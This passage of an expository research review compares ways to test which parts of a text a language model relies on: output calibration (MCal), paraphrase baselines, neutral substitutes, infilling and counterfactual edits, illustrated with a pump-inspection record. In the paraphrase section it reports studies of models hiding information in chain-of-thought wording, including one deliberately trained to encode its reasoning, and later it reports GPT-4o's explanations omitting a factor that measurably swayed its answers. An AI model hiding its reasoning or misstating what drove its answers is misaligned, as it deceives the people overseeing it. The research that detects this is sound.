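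Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, proposed a correction called MCal in March 2026. It leaves the model frozen and adjusts only its logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. If z is the list of logits, one for each possible answer, then

corrected z = Wz + b

Here W is a square table of numbers and b is a list of constants. A question with four options needs only 20 numbers, 16 in W and 4 in b. MCal learns them from pairs of intact and damaged inputs, fitting them so that the corrected output for each damaged input matches the model's answer to the intact one. The fitting problem is convex, meaning that any solution that small adjustments can't improve is the best overall. The skew depends on how much of the input is missing, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each removal rate.

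Their language tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. They replaced between 0 and 90 per cent of the words with the string "UNKWORDS". The table gives the missingness bias, averaged over removal rates, for this replacement and three alternatives.

| Method | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| "UNKWORDS" without correction | 0.161 | 0.189 |
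| Cutting the words out | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Blocking attention to the words | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| "UNKWORDS" with MCal | 0.0009 | 0.009 |

Cutting words out barely changed the bias on MedQA and increased it on MedMCQA. Blocking attention reduced it on both datasets, much more on MedQA. MCal removed nearly all of the bias without making the model less accurate. Some of its advantage comes from using a separate correction for each removal rate. A single correction for all rates typically did worse than retraining the model on damaged inputs.

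Because such a simple adjustment works, Sridhar and colleagues argue that missingness bias is often superficial, a flaw in the model's outputs and not in how it represents its input. That fairly describes what they measured, but their formula compares only the totals for each answer. A classifier that wrongly changed half of its "yes" answers to "no", and an equal number of "no" answers to "yes", would have a missingness bias of zero. Sridhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the bias may be harder to correct in some kinds of model.

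The evidence that MCal improves explanations comes mainly from brain scans. With MCal, the features that two explanation methods ranked highest did more to preserve the model's prediction. For text, Sridhar and colleagues show selected MedQA questions answered by GPT-4o-mini. On a question about the drug cyclophosphamide, MCal gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of the drug's toxicity. They say medical experts would still need to judge whether such changes are improvements.

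### What an output correction can fix

MCal is best suited to correcting the part of the abnormality effect that shifts all damaged inputs in the same direction. A constant correction can leave a lot uncorrected. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score, about three-quarters of GPT-4o's drop in accuracy remained.

A constant correction also leaves the ranking of sentences unchanged. Suppose that deleting three sentences separately lowers the log-odds of "yes", log(p / (1 − p)), by 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If a correction adds 0.3 to the log-odds whenever a sentence is missing, the drops become 1.2, 0.1 and −0.2. The investigator may now decide that the second sentence hardly matters, but it still ranks second. MCal's table W can change the ranking, though it uses only the logits.

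MCal is also difficult to apply to open-ended answers, because a chatbot chooses each token from its whole vocabulary, which for Llama 3 has about 128,000 entries. A full table W would contain about 16 billion numbers, twice as many as the 8-billion-parameter model it was meant to correct. Sridhar and colleagues warn that a table with too many entries will overfit, and suggest using only its diagonal or penalising large values. They tested MCal only on tasks with a fixed set of labels or options, so its value for scoring a chatbot's free-text answers is unknown.

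The correction might also remove part of what the investigator wants to measure. MCal learns to recover the model's answer to the intact input, even when the damaged input no longer contains the evidence for that answer. Where the drift is a sensible response to losing that evidence, correcting it would make the content effect look smaller than it is. The corrected scores also describe the model and MCal together, although the investigator asked about the model alone.

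No correction of this kind can restore a lost antecedent. Without (2), the pump record is word for word what someone might write if Ruth Bell had designed the pump and then found the crack herself. The model receives the same text in both cases, so it produces the same logits, and MCal turns them into the same answer. Any adjustment that gave Maria Okafor as the answer for the shortened record would also do so when the correct answer was Ruth Bell. A visible placeholder would make the two texts different, but it wouldn't include the information needed to identify who found the crack.

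## What do paraphrase and infilling measure instead?

Correcting the output cannot restore a lost antecedent, so an investigator may prefer to replace a sentence rather than delete it. The replacement can repeat the original in different words (a paraphrase), contain slightly less information (a neutral substitute), or come from a generative model given only the surrounding text (infilling). In each case the tested model receives fluent text with no gap.

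### Paraphrase

Sentence (2) of the pump record could be paraphrased as "In March, Maria Okafor carried out an inspection of it." The information is the same, so the answer should stay the same whether the model relied on the inspection or ignored it. A paraphrase therefore can't show whether the model used the information in (2). If the answer changes, the output depended on the wording.

A paraphrase can keep every fact and still weaken the link between a pronoun and its antecedent. For example, "In March it had an inspection by Maria Okafor" makes the pump the subject, which lowers Maria Okafor's rank in centering theory as an antecedent for "She". Keeping people in the same grammatical role is safer if a later pronoun refers to them.

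In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used paraphrase to test whether a model's word choice or punctuation carried information that helped it answer but that human readers couldn't see. They tested a 175-billion-parameter chatbot on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A second language model reworded the first sentence of the chatbot's reasoning, then the first two, and so on. The researchers didn't show this second model the question, so that it wouldn't steer the reasoning towards the right answer. Each time, the chatbot continued from the reworded part and gave its answer. The researchers didn't reword whole chains of thought because the last steps almost always state the answer.

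Accuracy hardly changed on almost all the tasks, and they concluded that the wording was probably not why reasoning helped. But a test like this can detect a loss only on tasks where reasoning helps. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, while on the other seven tasks the change ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 4.4.

Newer models trained to reason at length are more sensitive to rewording. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open models on problems that all of them could solve. They stopped the reasoning at five points, had another model reword everything up to the cut, and let the original model finish from there eight times. The models still usually reached the right answer, but rewording lowered accuracy more consistently than any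 of six other changes, including false facts and random characters.

Von Recum and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". About 15 per cent of sentences in normal reasoning expressed doubt, compared with 7 per cent in the reworded text and 8 per cent in what the models wrote next. Adding "Wait" after the reworded text helped a little on logic problems, by 3.0 points at the earliest cut and 0.2 at the latest. Rewording isn't quite comparable with the other changes, because it altered all the reasoning so far, while each of the others altered a single step. Besides varying the style, "Wait" prompts the model to check its work, so a paraphrase that drops it loses something useful even if it keeps every fact about the problem.

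Rewording one step seems to matter less. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (October 2026) tested whether models could find the step where a recorded task went wrong. It reports that rewording the reasoning at that step changed GPT-4.1's accuracy from 61.1 to 62.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.6 to 58.9 per cent, differences small enough to be chance.

A null result is more convincing if the test can detect dependence on wording when it exists. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in a code that replaced numbers and key terms with other words. They scored the effect of a paraphrase as

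score = (log p′ − log p) / −(log p′ + log p)

where p is the probability of the answer after the original reasoning and p′ its probability after the paraphrase. A score near 0 means that the wording made little difference, and a score near −1 means that the answer depended on it. The score separated the coded model from an ordinary one, though the signal weakened late in training on one of the three tasks. It also magnifies small changes when a model is nearly certain. A fall from 0.99 to 0.97 and a fall from 0.90 to 0.73 both score about −0.5.

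### Paraphrase as a baseline

Paraphrase is also useful for judging other edits, because it shows how much a model's output changes when the text loses no information. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.1 per cent when they paraphrased one sentence instead. The first figure alone could have been mistaken for evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

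The paraphrase has to alter about as much text as the edit under test. When Llama-3.1-8B judged whether patients could manage at home, it changed 6 per cent of its answers after paraphrases that altered 5 per cent of the tokens, and 14 per cent after paraphrases that altered 60 per cent. Yang and colleagues therefore match the two edits for length and calculate, for each text i,

Δᵢ = d(original, edited text) − d(original, paraphrase)

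where d measures how far the model's answer probabilities moved. They then test whether the average Δ is above zero. In a reanalysis of an earlier study of gender and writing style in medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests found an effect larger than the baseline. The method can still detect a strong effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87 per cent of the smaller model's answers, 84 points more than a paraphrase did.

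Running the same prompt several times doesn't adequately replace this baseline. In the same reanalysis, 14 of 24 comparisons exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing.

The baseline can be large for recent models too. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), three rewordings of the instructions each changed 11 to 16 per cent of the yes-or-no labels that gemini-3.1-flash-lite gave to 1,000 tasks. Using several paraphrases also shows how much their effects vary. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of how models respond to pressure from users, found that results varied 2.1 times as much between kinds of pressure as between wordings of the same kind of pressure.

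Paraphrases that change the meaning make the baseline too high, which can hide a real effect. An audit of 400 paraphrases in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) found 13 that changed a number. Another paraphrase replaced "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" with "the remaining 3", so part of the arithmetic was already done for the model.

Deleting (2) removes 6 of the pump record's 31 words, so a fair baseline would paraphrase about a fifth of the record. Suppose such paraphrases move the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to between 0.93 and 0.97 (these numbers are invented). Deleting (2) lowers it to 0.80, well outside that range. The content effect of 0.01 in the earlier worked example is smaller than the shifts of up to 0.02 from paraphrasing, so an investigator couldn't distinguish it from zero. But paraphrases leave "She" referring to Maria Okafor,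 so this baseline can't show how much of the fall to 0.80 came from the pronoun's new meaning.

### Neutral substitutes

A neutral substitute keeps whatever the other sentences depend on in (2) but removes the fact being tested. The investigator first has to choose which fact to test, because (2) contains several.

| Fact under test | Substitute for (2) | Effect on the other sentences |
|---|---|---|
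| The month | Maria Okafor inspected it. | "She" and "again" keep their meanings |
| The inspector's name | A woman inspected it in March. | "She" still has the right antecedent, and "again" still has an earlier inspection |
| The inspection | Maria Okafor saw it in March. | "She" keeps its antecedent, but "again" loses the earlier inspection |

Each substitute contains only what the original record already implies, so it removes information without adding a claim. "Someone inspected it in March" would also do this, but it is a weaker choice because a reader might then take "She" to be Ruth Bell.

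The substitute without the name helps with "Who found the crack?", which the earlier control couldn't test because its rewrites repeated the name. With "A woman" in (2), the name is gone but the pronoun still has an antecedent. A model that reads the record correctly should now reply that the record doesn't give the person's name, whereas after a plain deletion the model might name Ruth Bell.

Testing the inspection itself is harder, because no version of (2) can omit the inspection and still supply the earlier event that "again" presupposes. The investigator would have to remove "again" from (5) in both the original and the edited record, so the result would apply to a slightly different text.

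*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) provides a large set of similar edits. People rewrote restaurant reviews so that one aspect, such as the food or the service, became positive, negative or unknown, and five other people then labelled each text. The collection grew from 2,299 reviews to 15,089 texts. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" has an overall rating of four stars. Removing the mention of lobster lowers the rating to three, and changing it to "terrible lobster" lowers it to two. Removing an opinion therefore has a different effect from reversing it, which is a reason to keep neutral substitutes separate from edits that assert a different fact.

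The version without the lobster is a deletion that a person has tidied up. It stays coherent because nothing else in the review refers back to the food. In the pump record, a substitute also has to supply the link that the deletion removes.

Language models can write such edits, but someone needs to check them. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) examined 50 model-written edits from each experiment and found that a few changed the target concept in some places but not others, and a few changed other concepts too. An edit that removed the inspection from the pump record but left "again" would be incomplete, while one that removed the month but also changed Maria Okafor's name would change too much. A second model can do a first check, as in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which prompts a model to judge whether an edit weakens one attribute and leaves everything else unchanged.

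A more direct check is to give the edited record to readers who haven't seen the original. If the month is the fact under test, they should still be able to say who found the crack and whether anyone had inspected the pump before June, but not when the first inspection took place. If they can't answer the first two questions, or can answer the third, the substitute should be rewritten.

### Infilling

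With infilling, a generative model writes the replacement, and the investigator averages the tested model's output over many possible replacements. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, proposed this for single tokens:

p(y | x without token i) = Σᵥ p(y | x with v in place of token i) · p(v | x without token i)

Here y is the classifier's label, x is the text, and v runs over the whole vocabulary, including the original token. The first factor is the classifier's probability for the label when v fills the gap. The second is BERT's probability for v given the rest of the text, so likely replacements get more weight. To save computation, the method skips tokens with a probability below 0.00001 and rescales the rest. The importance score is the drop in log-odds from the original text to this average.

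One of their examples is a review that reads "It's also, clearly, great fun." A classifier gave "positive" a probability of 0.979, which fell to 0.890 when a padding symbol replaced the second comma, a large drop for a comma. The probability was 0.977 with "a" in that position and 0.457 with "not". But BERT gave "not" a probability of only 0.002 there, so it barely affected the average.

Across 500 explanations of film-review classifications, words that people had labelled neutral averaged an importance score of 0.053 with infilling and 0.175 with padding. This fits the idea that padding makes unimportant words look important, though the classifier may use words that people consider neutral. Kim and colleagues also found that replacing the top-ranked words lowered the classifier's confidence faster when the ranking came from infilling. The test itself favours infilling, however, because BERT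 also supplied the replacement words there. Hase and colleagues' comparison of removal methods was less favourable to averaging over infilled words.

There are far too many possible sentences to sum over, so an investigator would generate a sample of replacements for (2) and average the results. These replacements can be fluent. In *Enabling Language Models to Fill in the Blanks*, Donahue, Lee and Liang (2020) trained models to fill in whole sentences, and people had difficulty identifying the machine-written ones in short stories.

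#### When the gap gives away its contents

The text surrounding a deletion often predicts what the investigator removed, which seriously weakens infilling as a test of reliance. In the pump record, "She found a crack in the seal" and "inspected the pump again" both suggest that the missing sentence reported an inspection, so a good infilling model will often write an inspection back in.

Suppose the question is "Did anyone check the pump before the launch was delayed?" and the full record gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Of the sampled replacements, 80 per cent report some kind of inspection and also give 0.95. The other 20 per cent, such as "It weighed nine kilograms", give 0.70. The average is

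0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90

so the score is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Counting only the replacements without an inspection, the drop is 0.25. If a share r of the replacements restores the fact, and those replacements work as well as the original, then

measured drop = (1 − r) × drop when the fact is missing

When r is 0.8, infilling measures a fifth of the drop. As r approaches 1, the score approaches zero, even if the model took the fact from (2).

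The name "Maria Okafor" is different because nothing else in the record predicts it. Few replacements would restore it, so a question about the inspector's name would get a high score. Infilling therefore measures how much the output depends on the parts of a sentence that the infilling model can't predict. A better infilling model predicts more and produces lower scores, even though the model under test hasn't changed.

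Infilling also doesn't guarantee that a pronoun keeps its original referent. If the replacement is "Her colleague Jane Moss tested it", then "She" probably refers to Jane Moss. If it is "It weighed nine kilograms", "She" refers to Ruth Bell. Averaging over replacements therefore mixes records in which different people found the crack.

Statisticians have a related dispute about whether a replacement should depend on the rest of the input. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) describes a causal objection to infilling, that removing a feature should break its connection with the remaining features, so it is a mistake to predict the replacement from them. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum take this position for almost all uses, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that ignoring the connection tests a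 model on inputs that never occur. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on whether the user wants to explain the model or the data.

Testing whether a model relied on a sentence favours breaking that sentence's connection to the rest of the text, but doing so can make the text incoherent. For example, replacing the sentence with one drawn at random from another document, such as "Olga Brandt ordered new gloves", would make Olga Brandt the person who found the crack. Where a neutral substitute exists, it avoids this problem by breaking the connection to a single fact and keeping the others, but somebody has to choose the fact and write the substitute.

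### Refilled text and off-distribution inputs

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how well refilling keeps a text in distribution for a model. They compared two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned to classify texts from the study's datasets and one trained to follow general instructions.

An attribution method first ranked a text's tokens by their importance to the classification. The researchers masked the top 10 per cent, and a separate editor model filled the gaps. If the classification didn't change, they masked another 10 per cent and tried again, up to half the text. The fewer tokens the editor had to replace to change the label, the better the attribution method did. The researchers gave the editor the target label, so it could turn praise into criticism, whereas Kim and colleagues' method samples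 likely text.

They calculated the negative log-likelihood of 200 original texts under the model being tested, and counted any altered text above the 99th percentile of those values as off-distribution. The table gives the percentage of altered film-review sentences that were off-distribution, with the range across three attribution methods.

| Treatment of the important tokens | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
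|---|---|---|
| Refilled by Pythia-1.4B | 0.7–1.3 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Refilled by Pythia-2.8B | 0.4–0.9 | 1.3–2.6 |
| Refilled by GPT-J-6B | 0.7–2.0 | 6.4–10.9 |
| Deleted | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Hidden by blocking attention | 0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Replaced with a mask token | 0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Replaced with an "unknown word" token | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |

For the instruction-tuned model, refilling was much better than any alternative, and mask tokens were among the worst. Masks were among the best options for BERT, but Gemma was trained to predict the next token rather than to fill in masks, so the method has to suit the model.

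The fine-tuned model's low figures are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh say that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to changes of style, which would make it more robust to damaged input. Fine-tuning may also make the model's likelihoods poor at detecting damage, since text full of mask tokens is not normal English.

The choice of replacement also affected which attribution methods appeared to work best. All the replacement methods produced similar rankings for the fine-tuned model, but for the instruction-tuned model only the three editors agreed closely with one another. This is a good reason not to rely on crude token replacement when testing a general-purpose model, though agreement between editors trained in the same way doesn't prove their ranking is correct. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that an editor might change the label by exploiting a shortcut in the classifier.

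These experiments altered scattered tokens in classification tasks, so the deletion figures are weak evidence about the effect of removing whole sentences. A likelihood threshold would also probably miss the error in the pump record with (2) removed, because the remaining text reads as ordinary English.

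## Does changing a fact work better than removing it?

A counterfactual edit replaces a fact with a different one instead of leaving it unstated, as a neutral substitute does. The investigator chooses a fact, changes it and only what else must change to keep the text coherent, and compares the model's outputs on the original and edited texts.

Changing a fact lets the investigator predict the new answer. Suppose the investigator replaces Maria Okafor with Elena Petrov in sentence (2) of the pump record and asks who found the crack. A model that takes the name from (2) should now answer "Elena Petrov". Damage to the text is unlikely to produce that answer, because the name appears only in the edited sentence. After a deletion, the investigator sees only that the old answer has become less likely, which could happen for several reasons.

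### Editing the pump record

Some facts can be changed without editing other sentences. With the new name in (2), "She" refers to Elena Petrov instead. Changing March to April also works, but changing it to July would put the first inspection after the June one, and "again" in (5) would no longer make sense.

The crack in (3) is harder to change. If (3) becomes "She found no fault in the seal" and the rest stays as it was, the middle of the record reads:

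> She found no fault in the seal. So the launch was delayed.

A sound seal is an odd reason for a delay, so a reader might blame the delay on the inspection itself, as when (3) was missing. Sentence (4) therefore has to change too. It could become "So the launch went ahead", which changes the outcome, or "The launch was delayed anyway", which keeps the outcome but suggests some other cause. The choice depends partly on the question, because "Was a fault found before the launch was delayed?" makes no sense if the launch went ahead.

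Either way, the edit now covers two sentences, and (3) alone can't take the credit for a change in the output. The investigator can separate the two by varying each of them, using "anyway" where the outcome doesn't follow from the inspection. Suppose the question is "Was the seal in good condition in March?" and the model gives "yes" these probabilities, which are invented:

| Sentence (3) | Launch delayed | Launch went ahead |
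|---|---|---|
| She found a crack | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| She found no fault | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Changing both sentences raises the probability by 0.93. Changing only (3) raises it by 0.82 if the launch is delayed and by 0.90 if it goes ahead. Statisticians call the 0.93 a total effect because it includes the consequences of the changed fact. They call the other two figures direct effects. An investigator needs a direct effect to answer a question about sentence (3), and the total effect to answer what would have happened if Maria Okafor had found no crack.

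### Deleting and reversing the same kind of passage

Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of the two approaches in *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*. They used HotpotQA and CoQA. CoQA is a set of conversations with questions about a story, in which people have marked the passage that supports each answer. They tested small and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all trained on these questions, and two versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. All these models are far weaker than current ones, so the rates below are historical.

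For the deletion test on CoQA, the researchers first cut each story off after the supporting passage, because later sentences sometimes repeated the answer. They then removed the passage. Since no story text came after it, the deletion could not leave a later sentence without its antecedent.

But the test also added text. Many answers were phrases that the smaller models had to copy from the story, so when a deletion removed the answer, the researchers put it back as a loose fragment. They did this in about three-quarters of the stories. One story originally ended with a woman holding a paper carrier bag. The altered version ended with only the words "paper carrier bag", and BERT still gave the bag as its answer when asked what she was carrying.

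For the reversal test, the researchers rewrote the supporting passages for 275 yes-or-no questions from CoQA so that each correct answer flipped. The table gives percentages for the larger models.

| Model | Old answer after deletion | Correct on original yes-or-no questions | Correct after reversal | Correct on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 57.8 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 52.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 55.7 | 94.2 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
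| XLNet-large | 44.3 | 90.2 | 68.7 | 59.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 46.4 | 88.0 | 61.1 | 53.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 28.0 | 94.2 | 61.5 | 56.7 |

A model whose answer survived the deletion could still have used the supporting passage when it was there and fallen back on the fragment when it wasn't. Chaturvedi and colleagues' conclusion that the passage was not a cause of the surviving answers is therefore too strong. When GPT-3.5 put the answer into a full sentence instead of a fragment, RoBERTa-large gave the old answer only 32.0 per cent of the time. The models had also had little training in answering "unknown", which was the correct answer to only about 1 per cent of the CoQA training questions.

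Reversing a fact tests for such a fallback better than deleting it, because the passage then contradicts the old answer. RoBERTa-large kept its originally correct answer in 73 of the 275 cases, so in those it either processed the new passage incorrectly or gave more weight to something else. When a model switches its answer, its output must depend on what the passage states, even if it could have produced the old answer without the passage.

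After the researchers trained the six smaller models to answer "unknown" when the passage was missing, the models did so on more than 90 per cent of the CoQA deletions, but they did no better on reversed passages. Noticing missing evidence and following changed evidence therefore seem to be separate skills.

Reversing a fact well took a lot of rewriting. Inserting "not" often disrupted the flow of a story and might have given the model a clue, so only about 25 of the 275 edits simply added or removed a negative word. To change the answer to whether a house had been broken into, the researchers replaced an apparently kicked-in door with an open one, "leaving the possibility that the killers had been invited in". They say that models generally handled the simple negations, but RoBERTa-large did little better on these than on the other edits. It kept its old answer in 6 of about 25 simple negations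 (roughly 24%) and 67 of about 250 other edits (roughly 27%).

### Human edits as a reference

The restaurant reviews in CEBaB contain both kinds of change, because people rewrote the same reviews to reverse an opinion or to leave it out. Abraham and colleagues used these pairs to calculate a reference value for the effect of each opinion:

effect = output(edited review) − output(original review)

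They did this for the star ratings people gave and the ratings a BERT model predicted. The table shows the average change in stars.

| Change in the review | Food, people | Food, BERT | Service, people | Service, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism becomes praise | +1.84 | +1.90 | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Criticism disappears | +1.37 | +1.00 | +0.91 | +0.89 |
| Praise disappears | −1.02 | −0.82 | −0.53 | −0.45 |

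Removing praise for the food from a review lowered BERT's rating by 0.82 stars, while changing the praise to criticism lowered it by 1.90. The results for service show why both tests are useful. Judging by the removals, service affected BERT's ratings about as much as people's. But changing criticism of the service to praise raised BERT's rating by 1.42 stars and people's by only 0.98. Each row used a somewhat different set of reviews, which may explain part of that gap.

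Researchers can also use the reference values to check explanation methods that estimate such effects without an edited text. Most of the methods that Abraham and colleagues tested did no better than a simple baseline, which found another review with the desired mix of opinions and compared the model's output on it with the output on the original review.

In 99 per cent of cases, most of the five people who labelled an edited review agreed that the human editor had changed the chosen aspect as intended. But the edits were often large, with sizes clustering around 0.28 and 0.77 on a scale from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (completely different). A change in BERT's rating could therefore partly reflect new wording, although wording that varies between editors should affect an average across reviews less than the result for a single review.

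### Edits written by a language model

*Walk the Talk?* tested whether chatbots' explanations mention the facts that actually influence their answers. GPT-4o listed the facts in each question, then rewrote the question with one fact removed or replaced. It made both kinds of edit to 30 questions about social bias, for a total of 268 edits. The researchers collected 50 answers to every version from each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured the effect of a fact as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers before and after an edit, averaged over the edits. Because 50 answers give a noisy estimate, they fitted a statistical model that assumes similar facts, such as two questions' details about gender, have effects of similar size.

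One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the chatbot is asked which of them is "generally incompetent". All three chatbots almost always replied that they couldn't tell. When GPT-4o removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. When it instead swapped their wealth, so that the man who asked for help was rich, both became more likely to choose him, and for GPT-3.5 the probability more than doubled.

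Removing the men's wealth showed that mentioning it had made the chatbots less likely to choose, probably because their developers had trained them to avoid judging people by social group. A swap can't show this, since both versions mention wealth, but only the swap showed that it mattered which man was rich. GPT-4o's explanations never cited wealth, although wealth had a measured effect of 0.64, compared with 0.03 for what the men were doing.

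Across the 30 questions, the correlation between a fact's effect and how often the explanations cited it was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o. With so few questions, the ranges of plausible values overlap heavily, so how the three chatbots rank is uncertain.

The effects of apparently irrelevant facts are a useful check on these numbers. In the bake-sale question, changing the event the men had signed up for had an effect of only 0.03 or 0.04. But in a question about whether a man or a woman was acting calmly after a party, edits to the time relative to the party had an effect of 0.40 on Claude, compared with 0.63 for gender. The time is almost no evidence of who was calm. Either Claude was sensitive to small details of the scene, or the edits changed something besides the time.

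#### Unintended changes

GPT-4o sometimes changed more than it should have. In a question about a Black man and a White woman, it identified race as one of the facts but then edited race and gender together, so the researchers relabelled the fact as "social identities". This edit had a large effect (1.24) on GPT-4o's own answers, but it is impossible to tell from the edit how much of that effect came from race.

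The researchers found errors in 3 of the 50 social-bias edits they checked and in 5 of 50 edits to medical exam questions. Only one of the 100 edited texts was incoherent. GPT-4o had deleted an ultrasound finding of a mass near the ovary, but the question still asked what "this adnexal mass" had developed from. A model told to remove a fact can leave a phrase without its antecedent, just as plain deletion can.

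A more recent project by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), *Would this change your answer?*, screens its edits before using them. The researchers looked for odd behaviour in chatbots' responses and had an AI agent investigate each case with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that picks a random number. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although its results could be higher than "max". Gemma misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which didn't change how the code worked, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

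Karvonen and colleagues warn that an edit can change several things at once. Some outputs also change for no clear reason, such as a story's heroine being named Anna instead of Sarah after a small rewording. They used language models to filter their evaluation data, removing experiments with confounded edits, results that didn't reproduce, or no coherent explanation. Removing the filters didn't change their main conclusions about how well tools for inspecting a model's internals help predict an edit's effect. That is reassuring for averages over many edits, but a single confounded edit can still mislead someone studying one document.

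Filters of this kind don't remove the effects of length and style. To control for those effects, an investigator needs a paraphrase baseline like that of Yang and colleagues.

### Which other facts should change?

An editor also has to decide what else would have been different. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this judgement by writing down in advance how the facts depend on one another. One of their datasets consists of invented interviews with nurses, in which length of service depends on age:

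T = 0.8A + ε, rounded and kept between 0 and 2

Age A is 0 for the youngest group (24–32) and 2 for the oldest (46–55). Service T is 0 for 4–9 years and 2 for 20–25 years, and ε stands for everything else that affects T. A nurse in the youngest group with ε = 0.05 has a T of 0.05, which rounds to 0. If the investigator changes her age group to 2 and keeps ε the same, T becomes 1.65, which rounds to 2. The edited interview therefore has to describe an older nurse with at least 20 years of service. Changing only her age would produce a coherent text about a different career, that of someone who started nursing late.

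Once the equations determine all the facts, GPT-4o writes the interview again from scratch, using the same outline and background details. Toker and colleagues treat the difference between a model's outputs on the two interviews as the true effect. They did the same for medical forum posts and job applications, then tested how well other methods could estimate these effects for five models, from small classifiers to GPT-4o.

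With edits written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the effects of two changes came out in the right order only 49 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. The best method, matching, which finds similar existing texts with the desired fact, got the order right 74 per cent of the time. Gat and colleagues (2023), however, had found that model-written edits beat matching on the CEBaB reviews. Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB favours such edits because it rewards imitating a human editor, and language models edit short texts much as people do.

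This is a fair warning about using one set of edits to validate another, but it doesn't show that small edits are a bad test of reliance. Gemini didn't know the equations the researchers had chosen, so it had to guess which other facts to change. It was also editing an existing text, whereas the reference was newly written and may differ in ways unrelated to the chosen fact. Human readers gave the pairs an average plausibility rating of 4.44 out of 5, but found only 84.7 per cent of the intended facts in the job applications.

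Telling the editor more about the equations didn't clearly help either. Toker and colleagues tried four sets of instructions on the job applications and report that the best one specified which facts could change and which should stay fixed. But in their published averages, a simpler instruction to keep every other fact the same did better, producing the right order 58 per cent of the time against 54. The difference is much too small to explain Gemini's poor results.

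For a single document such as the pump record, the investigator can at least see the links and state which ones the edit followed. Comparing the model's outputs on the original and edited records then gives the exact effect of that edit on that model. A test of reliance doesn't always need to establish whether someone would have written the edited record if the seal had been sound.

### One alternative among many

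A counterfactual edit replaces one fact with another, so its result depends on the replacement. Changing March to April might not affect the model's answer, while changing it to March of the previous year might. A small effect could mean that the model did not use the month, or that it used the month but treated the two options as equivalent.

Trying several replacements can reveal a pattern that a single one couldn't. In the random-number case, the agent found that "upper" and "lower" caused the same mistake as "max" and "min", while "multiplier" and "offset" prevented it, as did "a" and "b". This suggests that the mistake came from names that imply a range.

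Some facts have no natural opposite. "Ruth Bell designed the pump" has many alternatives but no obvious one, and "Ruth Bell didn't design the pump" would be a strange way to begin a record. With numbers, it can be hard to tell whether a change matters. *Walk the Talk?* removed facts from its medical questions but didn't change any, because its authors couldn't say, for instance, whether changing a measure of heart function from 30 to 35 was a meaningful difference.

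Removal had its own problem there, because other details often revealed the missing fact. In a question about a young woman with anorexia, deleting the diagnosis had an effect of 0.04 or less on all three chatbots, perhaps because the text still described her refusing meals and calling herself fat. Replacement is less vulnerable to this problem, since the model can read the new value instead of inferring the old one. But a replacement that contradicts the surrounding details tests how the model handles a conflict. To avoid the conflict, the investigator would also have to change the details about her meals and her view of her weight, and the result would no longer isolate the effect of the diagnosis.

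### When deletion is the better question

Deletion is the natural test for deciding whether to keep a sentence, as when an engineer wants to shorten a prompt or a developer considers dropping an instruction. Karvonen and colleagues describe a chatbot that invented a file name when asked to use a tool, because its prompt told it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, the chatbot pointed out that the file was missing. The developer needed to know the effect of removing the rule, and reversing it would have created a new instruction with its own effects.

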